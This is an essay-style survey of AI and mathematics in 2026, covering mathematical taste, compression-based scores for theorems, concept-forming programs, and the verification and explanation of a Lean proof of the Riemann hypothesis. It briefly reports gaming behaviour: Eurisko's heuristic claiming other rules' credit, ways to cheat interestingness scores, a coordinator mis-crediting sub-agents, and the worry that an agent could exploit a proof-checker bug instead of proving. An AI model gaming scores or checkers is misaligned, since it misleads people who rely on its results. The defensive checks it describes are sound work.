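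Even detailed records can be wrong about who deserves credit. Claude wrote the account of the August search and the notes on E2's transcript, and no person edited the account. While writing it, Claude found that the coordinator had twice credited the wrong sub-agents, including for the repair to E2's argument. Claude also compiled the timeline for the Riemann proof, and Alpöge warned that some entries paraphrased mathematics that Alpöge did not know well. Other number theorists could not yet follow the argument, so they could not independently judge which steps had been hard or who had supplied them.

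## Mathematical taste and beauty in a learned system

People chose all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Mathematicians call the judgement behind such choices taste. It covers whether problems, definitions, steps and proofs are worth having, not just whether they are correct.

Proving that the first n odd numbers add up to n² requires choosing what to try next, such as small cases, a figure or algebra. Once the theorem is proved, someone has to decide whether it and similar results are worth keeping. For example, n consecutive odd numbers starting from 7 add up to n² + 6n, which is true but hardly worth naming. If there are two correct proofs, one by induction and one from a square of dots, someone also has to choose one for a textbook. A program could be good at any one of these three tasks and bad at the others.

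In 2015 Gowers predicted that computers good enough to prove results would also become good at deciding which results to prove (Freiberger and Thomas, *The future of proof*, 2015). Computers have since become good enough to prove results. *PatternMiner* (2026) describes good conjectures as the new shortage now that proofs are becoming abundant.

### Beauty as a filter

In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré argued that a mathematician's unconscious mind combines ideas in great numbers, nearly all of them useless, and that only combinations that appeal to the sense of beauty reach consciousness. His main evidence was his own experience. A key idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he was not thinking about mathematics. He also noticed that sudden ideas that turned out to be false would usually have been elegant if true, which suggests that the unconscious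 mind selects ideas for elegance rather than truth.

Jacques Hadamard collected other mathematicians' accounts of how they worked, and in 1945 he came to much the same view as Poincaré. But nobody can observe their own unconscious, so these accounts can't show that the rejected combinations ever existed. A simpler explanation may be that experience teaches mathematicians which ideas tend to work, and they feel that knowledge as beauty.

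G. H. Hardy was more interested in finished mathematics. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), he wrote that a beautiful proof is unexpected, inevitable and economical, and gave Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes as an example. He also wanted theorems to be serious, meaning that they connect many mathematical ideas. His example of a theorem that is a little surprising but not serious is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089).

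Tao's essay *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists about 20 qualities, including rigour, elegance, usefulness and depth, and doesn't try to reduce them to one. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, summarise the essay as arguing that good mathematics, however one first defines it, tends to fit into a larger story. That fit is difficult to score, because the rest of the story may not exist yet when someone proves the theorem.

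### What people find beautiful

In 2014, Semir Zeki and colleagues, including the mathematician Michael Atiyah, looked for a physical sign of mathematical beauty. Fifteen mathematicians rated 60 formulas and then looked at them in a brain scanner. Part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that also responds to beauty in music and painting, was more active when a mathematician viewed formulas they had rated more beautiful. So when mathematicians call a formula beautiful, they are probably describing a real experience, similar to finding music or a painting beautiful. The scans don't show which features of a formula cause that experience.

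In 2015, Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein found little support for the idea that simplicity makes a proof beautiful. They asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. Ratings of "beautiful" and "simple" were almost unrelated, which suggests that the number of lines in a proof may be a poor measure of its beauty.

In 2019, Samuel Johnson and Stefan Steinerberger asked people without mathematical training to match four short mathematical arguments with landscape paintings by aesthetic similarity, and asked others to match them with piano music. People tended to agree on the matches, and ratings of elegance, depth and clarity correlated with ratings of beauty. Some of the aesthetic response to mathematics therefore doesn't depend on professional training, although the study used only four arguments, all much easier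 to follow than research mathematics.

### Beauty as compression

Most formal proposals start from the idea that good mathematics lets people say a lot in a few words. The theoretical version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks* (Pantsar, 2024) compares a string of 20 b's, which has the short description "20 times b", with 20 random characters, which have no short description. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so researchers use the length of a particular description instead.

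Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, argued that how interesting something is depends on how much shorter its description has just become, not on how short it is. The first 100 square numbers take 358 digits to write out. Someone who spots the pattern can replace them with a phrase of about 20 characters, saving about 340. Seeing the same list again saves nothing more, and random digits never save anything because they have no pattern. In Schmidhuber's theory, an agent should look for the experiences that it expects will let it shorten its descriptions the most, which explains why both the obvious and the incomprehensible are boring.

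Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin proposed in 2024 to judge a whole collection of theorems. A good collection is short, but many provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. If two theorems are equally long, and one brings 1,000 new statements within five steps while the other brings only ten, the first is the better addition. This is close to what Hardy meant by seriousness. Unlike a count of the proofs already in a library, this measure includes statements nobody has proved yet. However, nobody can list all of those statements, and most aren't worth proving.

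Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, worked out scores for single theorems and definitions. They argue that the mathematics people value is the small part of all valid deductions that definitions and lemmas can shorten dramatically. The longest entry in Mathlib would take about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols if someone replaced every definition in it with its contents. Their two scores are, in simplified form,

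taste = length with every definition written out / length as written

interest = length of the proof / length of the statement.

One way to measure a theorem's interest is to divide the length of its proof by the length of its statement, so a theorem with a 20-symbol statement and a 600-symbol proof scores 30. Fermat's Last Theorem would score very high. But Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that a routine calculation can also have a short statement and a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

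### What a lemma is worth

Compression is easiest to measure for lemmas. Suppose a lemma takes 40 lines to prove and then saves 12 lines in each of ten other proofs. Its value is

10 × 12 − 40 = 80 lines.

Using the lemma only three times would add four lines overall, but using it four times would save eight. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) uses a similar quantity, called the save-value, to pick out promising lemmas from a large set of proofs.

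The figure of 80 lines is an incomplete measure of the lemma's value. The ten other proofs may not exist yet when someone proves the lemma. If a new tactic later does those 12 lines automatically, the lemma's value by this measure drops to −40, although the mathematics hasn't changed. A lemma about rearranging sums could save as many lines as an idea that explains why ten theorems are true. And if nobody could have found a certain proof without the lemma, there is nothing to compare that proof's length with.

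Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, used this kind of accounting to compare proofs written by people and by AI. Suppose a proof contains an intermediate claim whose own proof has size p, and uses it u times. Stating the claim once saves u − 1 copies of its proof, but costs one extra step for each use and one for the claim itself. It is therefore worth stating when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

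A claim of size 12 that a proof uses twice passes easily, since 12 is more than 3, but a claim used only once never passes.

Aryal compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Among proofs of at least ten steps, intermediate claims made 40% larger, compared with 13% in Mathlib. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible by stating repeated pieces once, while Mathlib's achieved 73%. Automated tactics account for part of the gap, because they fill proofs with repetitive material that no author can reorganise. Excluding proofs that use these tactics, the figures were 55% and 86%. Mathlib is carefully reviewed, but two human research projects outside it still reached 82%.

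This is weak evidence that the AI had worse taste in proofs. In every collection, stating repeated pieces only once could halve the length of at most 2.3% of proofs. About three-quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used only once, and such claims may still help a reader follow the argument. Aryal's method also detects only identical pieces. It would miss the 40-line lemma in the example, which must do more than name a repeated passage because it replaces only 12 lines at a time.

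Pantsar recounts that as early as the 1950s, the Logic Theory Machine found a proof of one theorem in *Principia Mathematica* that people judged more elegant than the original by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. The program's creators submitted the proof to a journal, which rejected it. The program itself did not compare the two proofs, and the judgment about elegance came afterwards from people.

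### Programs that choose their own mathematics

A program that decides what to keep needs a standard for what is interesting. Lenat's AM had one in its handwritten heuristics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes testing whether such a program keeps making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. No known system had passed this test by April 2026.

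HR, which Simon Colton developed with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh in the late 1990s, needed far fewer rules than AM. It built new concepts from old ones with a few general operations, such as counting the objects that satisfy a condition. It then scored each concept on simple measures, including comprehensibility and applicability. Comprehensibility was 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the concept, so a concept that took four steps scored 0.25. Applicability was the share of known examples that fit the concept, so "even" scored 0.5 among the numbers from 1 to 100.

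HR's best-known invention is the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. Twelve is refactorable because it has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) and is divisible by 6. These numbers have some attractive properties, such as that every odd one is a perfect square. Colton later learned that mathematicians had already defined them under another name. HR was therefore not the first to invent them, but the rediscovery is rather good evidence of taste, since people had independently thought the same concept worth studying.

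#### Minimo

Minimo has no handwritten measures except difficulty. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, gave it only the axioms of a subject and a neural network that had learned nothing yet. The subjects were propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. One network does everything:

1. It writes conjectures. A program restricts each choice of symbol so that the result is always a proper mathematical statement, even if a false one.
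2. It tries to prove them with Monte Carlo tree search, supplying both the policy and the value estimates.
3. It trains on the proofs it finds. It also learns how hard each conjecture was, judged by how unlikely the network had considered the steps of the proof.
4. It writes new conjectures, aiming for ones that are hard but still provable.

When a search fails to prove its target statement but proves a different one along the way, the program can treat that second statement as the original goal. This produced hundreds of extra conjectures with proofs.

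As training went on, Minimo wrote harder conjectures and got better at proving them. It also got better at proving theorems it had not seen in training, from a logic textbook and an introductory Lean game. So a preference for difficulty can teach a program some useful skills, but it isn't enough for taste. Like Self-play Theorem Prover, Minimo has no way to check whether a hard statement is worth proving, and it also never invents a definition.

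*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) adds an opponent, which formal proof lacks. One agent looks for a statement that seems provable from the data, while a sceptical agent controls which data the first one sees and is rewarded for making it fail. A conjecture has to hold up against the awkward examples the sceptic picks, which is closer to how mathematicians argue about a new idea.

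#### Learning a measure of interest

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the scores that HR's designers had written by hand. A language model wrote short programs that rated how interesting a concept was. Each program guided an HR-like system for 60 seconds at a time and earned a point for every concept or statement on a fixed list that the system rediscovered. The language model then wrote new programs based on the best ones. In one version, it also picked out useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse.

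The lists had 180 entries for number theory, taken from a textbook, and 67 for a finite number system with 27 elements. The table gives the average number of entries rediscovered:

| How the system chose concepts | From zero and "next number" | From basic arithmetic | Finite number system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Programs that GPT-4o wrote in one try (average) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
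| Best evolved program | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Best evolved program, with reusable pieces | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Learning helped a lot, especially when the system started from basic arithmetic, where it went on to discover powers and prime numbers. The reusable pieces made no clear difference. Comprehensibility, the best of HR's measures, beat the average program that GPT-4o wrote without feedback.

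But the best score is only about 13% of the number theory list, and most of what the system found was definitions, not theorems. The programs were also rewarded and tested on the same list, so they had learned which concepts lead towards the contents of a particular textbook. That may not help in a subject that has no textbook yet.

### Comparing models' preferences with people's

A developer could ask a language model what is interesting instead of inventing a measure. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with those of 63 people recruited online in *A Matter of Interest*. Each person rated ten school competition problems and variants of them from 0 to 100. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. Ratings from one half of the participants accounted for 72% of the variation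 in the other half's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

The averages don't show how widely people's ratings of a problem varied, while most models gave much the same rating each time. People also separated interest from difficulty more than the reasoning models did. A typical participant's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with at least 90% for the reasoning models. The team also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting, and the models mostly failed to reproduce the range of their answers.

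Models could write problems that people enjoyed, once the researchers had removed the faulty ones, but they were worse at judging problems. No model's ratings of model-written problems had a clear relationship with people's ratings. A program that writes its own conjectures and picks the best would depend on the ability to judge model-written work.

None of these participants took part as research mathematicians. Gangloff studied choices that mathematicians make in their work, such as which theorems Mathlib's contributors list as the main results of a file, which ones appear on lists of important theorems, and which ones have names. Gangloff then took pairs of theorems from the same subfield, one that mathematicians had singled out and one that they hadn't, and tested how often a score ranked the first higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

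| Score | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof / length of statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| How much later theorems use it | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Everything measurable when someone proves it | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| The last two combined | 81% | 87% | 84% |

The first row is essentially Aksenov and colleagues' measure of interest. It is informative, but a combination of measurements predicts much better. Mathematicians tended to single out theorems whose proofs were long relative to their statements, especially when those proofs relied on a long chain of earlier results from several subfields. Knowing how much later theorems used a result did not improve the prediction, which helps a program that has to judge a theorem immediately, before that information exists.

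For definitions, by contrast, the measurements available at the start were right only 61% of the time, and the language model 55%. Later use did better, at 68%. People seem to value a theorem for what it contains and a definition for what it makes possible. In the earlier paper on mathematical creativity, Gangloff had suggested that a program could judge a new concept by how much follows from it. That would fit these results, but the program would have to develop each concept for some time before it could select which ones to keep.

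The language model in the table dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better. Contributors may also list a theorem for teaching purposes or out of habit, so being singled out is an imperfect sign that a theorem is interesting.

### Whether taste is only history

Mathematicians may value a theorem because their teachers did, in which case measuring the proof will not explain the theorem's appeal. Aksenov and colleagues accept that history and culture influence what people find interesting. Some of Gangloff's results also suggest this influence. When the language model was given the proofs as well as the statements, it outperformed the measurements only on the lists of important theorems, apparently because it had learned which results mathematicians teach and celebrate.

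Taste does not appear to be entirely local, though. Gangloff applied the preferences learned from Mathlib to Metamath's library, which other people had built in a different logic. The Mathlib preferences predicted which theorems were on a well-known list of 100 theorems 77% of the time, compared with 78% for preferences learned from Metamath itself. Subfields of mathematics didn't need separate preferences either. Individual authors had their own tastes, but these were small compared with what everyone shared.

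The agreement did not extend to Metamath results with ordinary names, such as the commutative law, where Mathlib's preferences did worse than guessing. Everyone in the study also belongs to today's mathematical culture, so the results can't separate what makes a theorem good from what modern mathematicians have all learned to like.

This objection is more damaging to a fixed formula than to a learned system, because a language model can learn a community's history from its writings. But a learned system's taste may be out of date. The French Academy rejected Galois's work on equations in 1831, and it was not published until 1846, 14 years after his death. A model that had learned its taste from the mathematicians of 1831 would probably have rejected it too.

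### How a score for taste goes wrong

A program that tries to maximise a score will find whatever the score fails to rule out. In Eurisko, for example, one heuristic took credit for other rules' discoveries. Tao warns, in a passage quoted by Gangloff, that AI in mathematics is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

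Aksenov and colleagues show how to cheat their own measure of interest. Their example is the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. The statement stays short even when k is enormous, because a number like 10^(10^10) takes few symbols to write, but the length of its proof must be at least roughly √k. A program could therefore change k repeatedly to produce theorems that score very high but that nobody would want to read.

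They suggest also counting how much a theorem helps to prove other valuable theorems, much as Google's PageRank rates a web page by the pages that link to it. That would exclude the isolated curiosities. But people soon learned to create web pages that existed only to link to one another, and a program could do the same with theorems. Schmidhuber's measure guards against this differently, because after the first few theorems of the family, the rest are predictable and bring no further progress. But a program could still move on endlessly to new but pointless patterns, such as numbers that are multiples of their own reversals in base 11, base 12 and so on.

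Scores also go wrong when nothing is gaming them. The evolved programs that Tsoukalas and colleagues studied rated the concept of equality far too highly, and the system filled up with redundant statements about it. In another of Gangloff's experiments, a language model wrote dull variants of real theorems, and a learned score was used to pick out the original. It picked correctly in 62% of cases, but mostly because it could use the preceding text in the file, which the author had written to lead up to the theorem. Without that text it was correct in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing, and even then it had partly learned patterns in the language model's writing.

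The best protection is probably to keep people's choices as a separate check that the program doesn't train on. Aryal similarly treats compression as a way to study proofs, not as a target for provers. Checking against people's choices slows a program down, since people can judge only a small part of what it produces.

### Whether provers already have taste in steps

The best argument that existing systems have taste comes from how they choose the next step in a proof. AlphaProof's search used its value estimates to drop most lines of attack before spending much time on them. Poincaré thought the sense of beauty played this role for mathematicians. If beauty in his sense is only an expert's feeling for what will work, then a strong prover has a version of it, learned much as an expert learns it, from experience of what worked before.

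General-purpose models can make such judgements more openly. The Gemini model that rated unfinished proofs for AlphaProof Nexus judged their plausibility, clarity and novelty, as a mathematician might. But the basic version succeeded without these ratings, so they were helpful but not essential. Models also still judged steps unreliably in August 2026, both in Gowers's conversations with ChatGPT and in the advice that Claude's coordinator gave its sub-agents during the work on the zeta function.

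A value estimate measures how close a prover is to a proof, so even a perfect one would not measure whether the theorem is worth proving. A prover could correctly estimate that Hardy's theorem about 8712 and 9801 is a few steps from a proof, but that would not make the theorem more worth proving. Minimo also uses its estimates of proof difficulty to choose its goals. This gives it a steady supply of difficult problems, but for most people difficulty is only part of what makes a problem interesting.

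## Correct proofs that people do not understand

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code, with no paper to explain it. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The proof had taken about six weeks to find, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release. Nobody had read it through, and nobody could yet explain why the theorem is true.

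### What the four checks ruled out

The communities worked through four questions that Buzzard had published in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) eight days before the announcement.

**Is the statement right?** Buzzard's example of a misstated theorem is a definition called `FermatsLastTheorem`, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean code can also prove less than the paper it comes with. In about 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

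For the Riemann hypothesis this check was easy, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. It was much harder for another of Buzzard's examples, the startup Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom had proved it. If a definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any proof of it, but a definition that was too broad could go unnoticed.

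Compiling the code rules out missing files and steps that Lean rejects, but it can be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and all got the same exported file.

A library could appear to prove the hypothesis while redefining a symbol or giving its name to an easier theorem. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

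The last worry was that the proof might exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that people found a number of them in Lean and other proof assistants that year. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had never seen one do so unasked. He built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. This guarantee assumes standard set theory, as most mathematics does. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's kernel and several checkers written by other people. They all read an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

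These checks leave almost no doubt that the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

In the same week, Alessandro Masullo hurriedly released a 940-page manuscript, written in a form mathematicians could read, that claimed to prove the same result without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the proof failed because it relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge's proof was correct, but mathematicians couldn't read it.

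### From 17 million lines to 43 pages

Alpöge first claimed that a written explanation had reached more than 250,000 pages, and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted three days later that the number was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary. He also said his code was full of junk, according to *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026).

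He was right that much of it could be cut. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems. It has a compact edition of 76,000 lines and a readable one of 300,000, according to Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran the compact edition through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it.

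The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, but at 50 lines a page it would still fill about 1,500 pages. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest version of a proof isn't necessarily the easiest to follow.

Other people wrote accounts in ordinary mathematical language, most of them with a great deal of help from AI:

| Account | Length | What a reader still has to trust |
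|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's working guide, second version | 265 pages | Thirteen unproved hypotheses |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account, drafted by Claude | 73 pages | Some steps, which it lists |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages | Details that an outline leaves out |
| A Google employee's account, written with Gemini | 43 pages | Everything, until a mathematician reviews it |

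*De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages* (Lausson, 2026) describes the last of these, which no mathematician had reviewed by 30 November.

Rubinstein's guide gives a partial explanation. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that follow from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. A reader can see how the argument ends and what it depends on, and can follow the simplest case in full, but has to look elsewhere to learn why the thirteen hypotheses hold.

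People have used a formal proof to understand an argument before. A presentation from Lean (2026) recounts how Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. Johan Commelin's team checked it in Lean and simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze said that Lean had helped people find their way through the "thick jungle" of the proof. But Commelin's team started from an argument that a person had devised and written down, whereas the people explaining the Riemann proof had to start from the code.

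### Tao's five stages

In August, three months before the Riemann proof, Tao had warned that a computer might soon verify a major theorem that nobody understood well enough to explain. His essay starts with a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and adds whatever that goal leaves out. He ends up with five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
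4. Other mathematicians absorb it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory of its subject.

In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, mathematicians find the most natural form of the theorem, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to related results and teach it to students. He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage, and the hardest to automate because it requires broad agreement. He also points out that AI models learned their mathematics from the textbooks and theories this process produced.

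Tao uses Goodhart's law to explain why one stage could advance without the others. In the past, someone who solved a hard problem usually had to develop a new technique, and then explained it to colleagues and taught it to students. Counting solved problems was therefore a reasonable way to measure overall progress. AI can raise the count without anyone developing, explaining or teaching a new technique. Tao thinks this is especially likely because models are good at producing whatever looks like success, and because companies profit from results they can advertise. He expects proofs to pile up faster than people can check them, write them up, referee them or work them into the standard theory.

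Tao quotes a 1994 essay by William Thurston, another Fields medallist, who thought mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". By that measure, the Riemann proof had achieved little when Alpöge released it.

Tao also proposes that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that people treat a proof nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge would have failed this test in November, since he said he couldn't produce anything readable. Mathematicians were eager for such a talk, and on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne discuss the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports.

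### Whether models can also explain

Tao accepts that models will get better at explaining proofs. In August he described their record as mixed. Their spelling and formatting were nearly perfect, but their explanations often gave too much space to trivial points and too little to the new ideas, and failed to relate a result to earlier work. Claude's long explanation of the Riemann proof also gave too much space to trivial points. According to Alpöge, its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

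Tao also worries about too much polish. People writing up a proof tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. A model can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao was very frustrated by Jean Bourgain's papers, but working through them taught him how Bourgain thought.

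There is also good evidence that models are improving at this work. The solutions that passed First Proof's second batch had to satisfy the referees on writing as well as correctness. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, had the model Fable 5.2 build an interactive introduction to the hypothesis, in which readers can switch on primes one at a time and watch a product approach the zeta function. That was easier than explaining the proof, because people have been explaining the hypothesis for more than a century. McBurnett is more impressed by how much people using AI had done within ten days to shorten and explain the Riemann proof.

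The 76,000-line version is the strongest evidence that models can help simplify a proof, but weaker evidence that they can explain one. A model can try thousands of cuts and keep the ones that work, because a program can confirm that the shorter proof still establishes the same theorem. There is no such check for whether a paragraph makes an idea clear. Sernau and his colleagues also worked on the shortening, so how much of it Claude did is uncertain.

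Tao's claim about the final stage is partly about skill and partly about agreement among mathematicians. A model might well find a more natural form of a theorem, and could write the textbook chapter, but mathematicians would still have to decide to teach from it. That decision will remain slow however good the models get, unless mathematicians start leaving it to the models.

### What mathematicians wanted from a proof

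Mathematicians who welcomed AI proofs often valued certainty most. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. A formal proof provides that. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI and Lean to check and improve his own papers, whose arguments he already understands. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of move 37, which astonished expert Go players in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

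Others thought certainty was only part of a proof's purpose. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. By their definition, Alpöge's code isn't yet a proof. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "proof" means, since they could accept that the hypothesis is true and still refuse to call the code a proof of it.

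*Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) traces the dispute to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. No mathematician could realistically read through all the cases the computer had checked. Enayat also draws on the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who argued in 1999 that proofs matter for the methods and connections they contain, not only because they show that theorems are true.

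The Riemann proof is a good example of Rav's point. Stepanov's argument mainly reproved results that Weil already had, but Alpöge and Claude built on its method half a century later. If a computer had merely confirmed Weil's results in 1969, Alpöge would have had no method to adapt. But it may be possible to build on a method that people do not yet understand. Axiom extended Alpöge's method within ten days, while number theorists were still struggling to follow it.

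Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, partly because mathematicians come to understand a proof by writing it, and reading a machine's version can't replace that. Weinreich compares a mathematician who relays AI results to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but learns nothing about chess. Weinreich also notes that Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample reported thoughts that an AI had generated. This supports the worry that people will become messengers for AI, but it also suggests that AI can already help explain a surprising result.

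As a remedy, Weinreich proposes that any mathematician who shows they understand a work as well as an author should can become a co-owner of it, even after publication. The Association for Human Mathematics, which grew out of an early version of Weinreich's essay, had about 700 members by late September. The Fields medallists' letter that Gowers declined to sign described a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians, and received 8,000 signatures.

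Some of the most experienced users of Lean took a position in between. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics with AI, but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more hopeful. According to McBurnett, they imagine AI agents distilling a huge library of machine-made mathematics into a form that people can enjoy, with mathematicians as its interpreters. They expect explanation and teaching to bring the recognition that now goes to whoever proves a theorem first. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says he already held these views.

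### A test for explanations

AI has progressed faster on work that a program can check, such as formal proof, than on open-ended work such as explanation. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, finding a reliable test of explanations might help models improve much faster at explaining proofs.

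The two editions of the shortened proof suggest that length, though easy to measure, is a poor target. A better test would be whether readers can do something new after reading a proof. Someone who understands Euclid's proof should be able to adapt it to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Given any finite list of such primes, they can multiply the primes together, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1. The new number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so at least one of its prime factors does too, and that factor can't be on the list.

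A researcher could test the explanation without judging its style by giving it to one group of readers and only the formal proof to another, then asking both groups to prove the new theorem in Lean. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second succeeded, the explanation would have raised the success rate by 40 percentage points.

For advanced mathematics, however, few readers are suitable, and each would need weeks or months. Models could replace them, but a text that helps a model may not help a person. A writer could also raise the score by including solutions to likely test questions. To prevent this, the researcher would need theorems that the writer had never seen, much as First Proof uses unpublished problems.

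Such a test would measure Tao's third stage and perhaps some of the fourth. It couldn't show whether an explanation had become standard, since that depends on what mathematicians still teach decades later.
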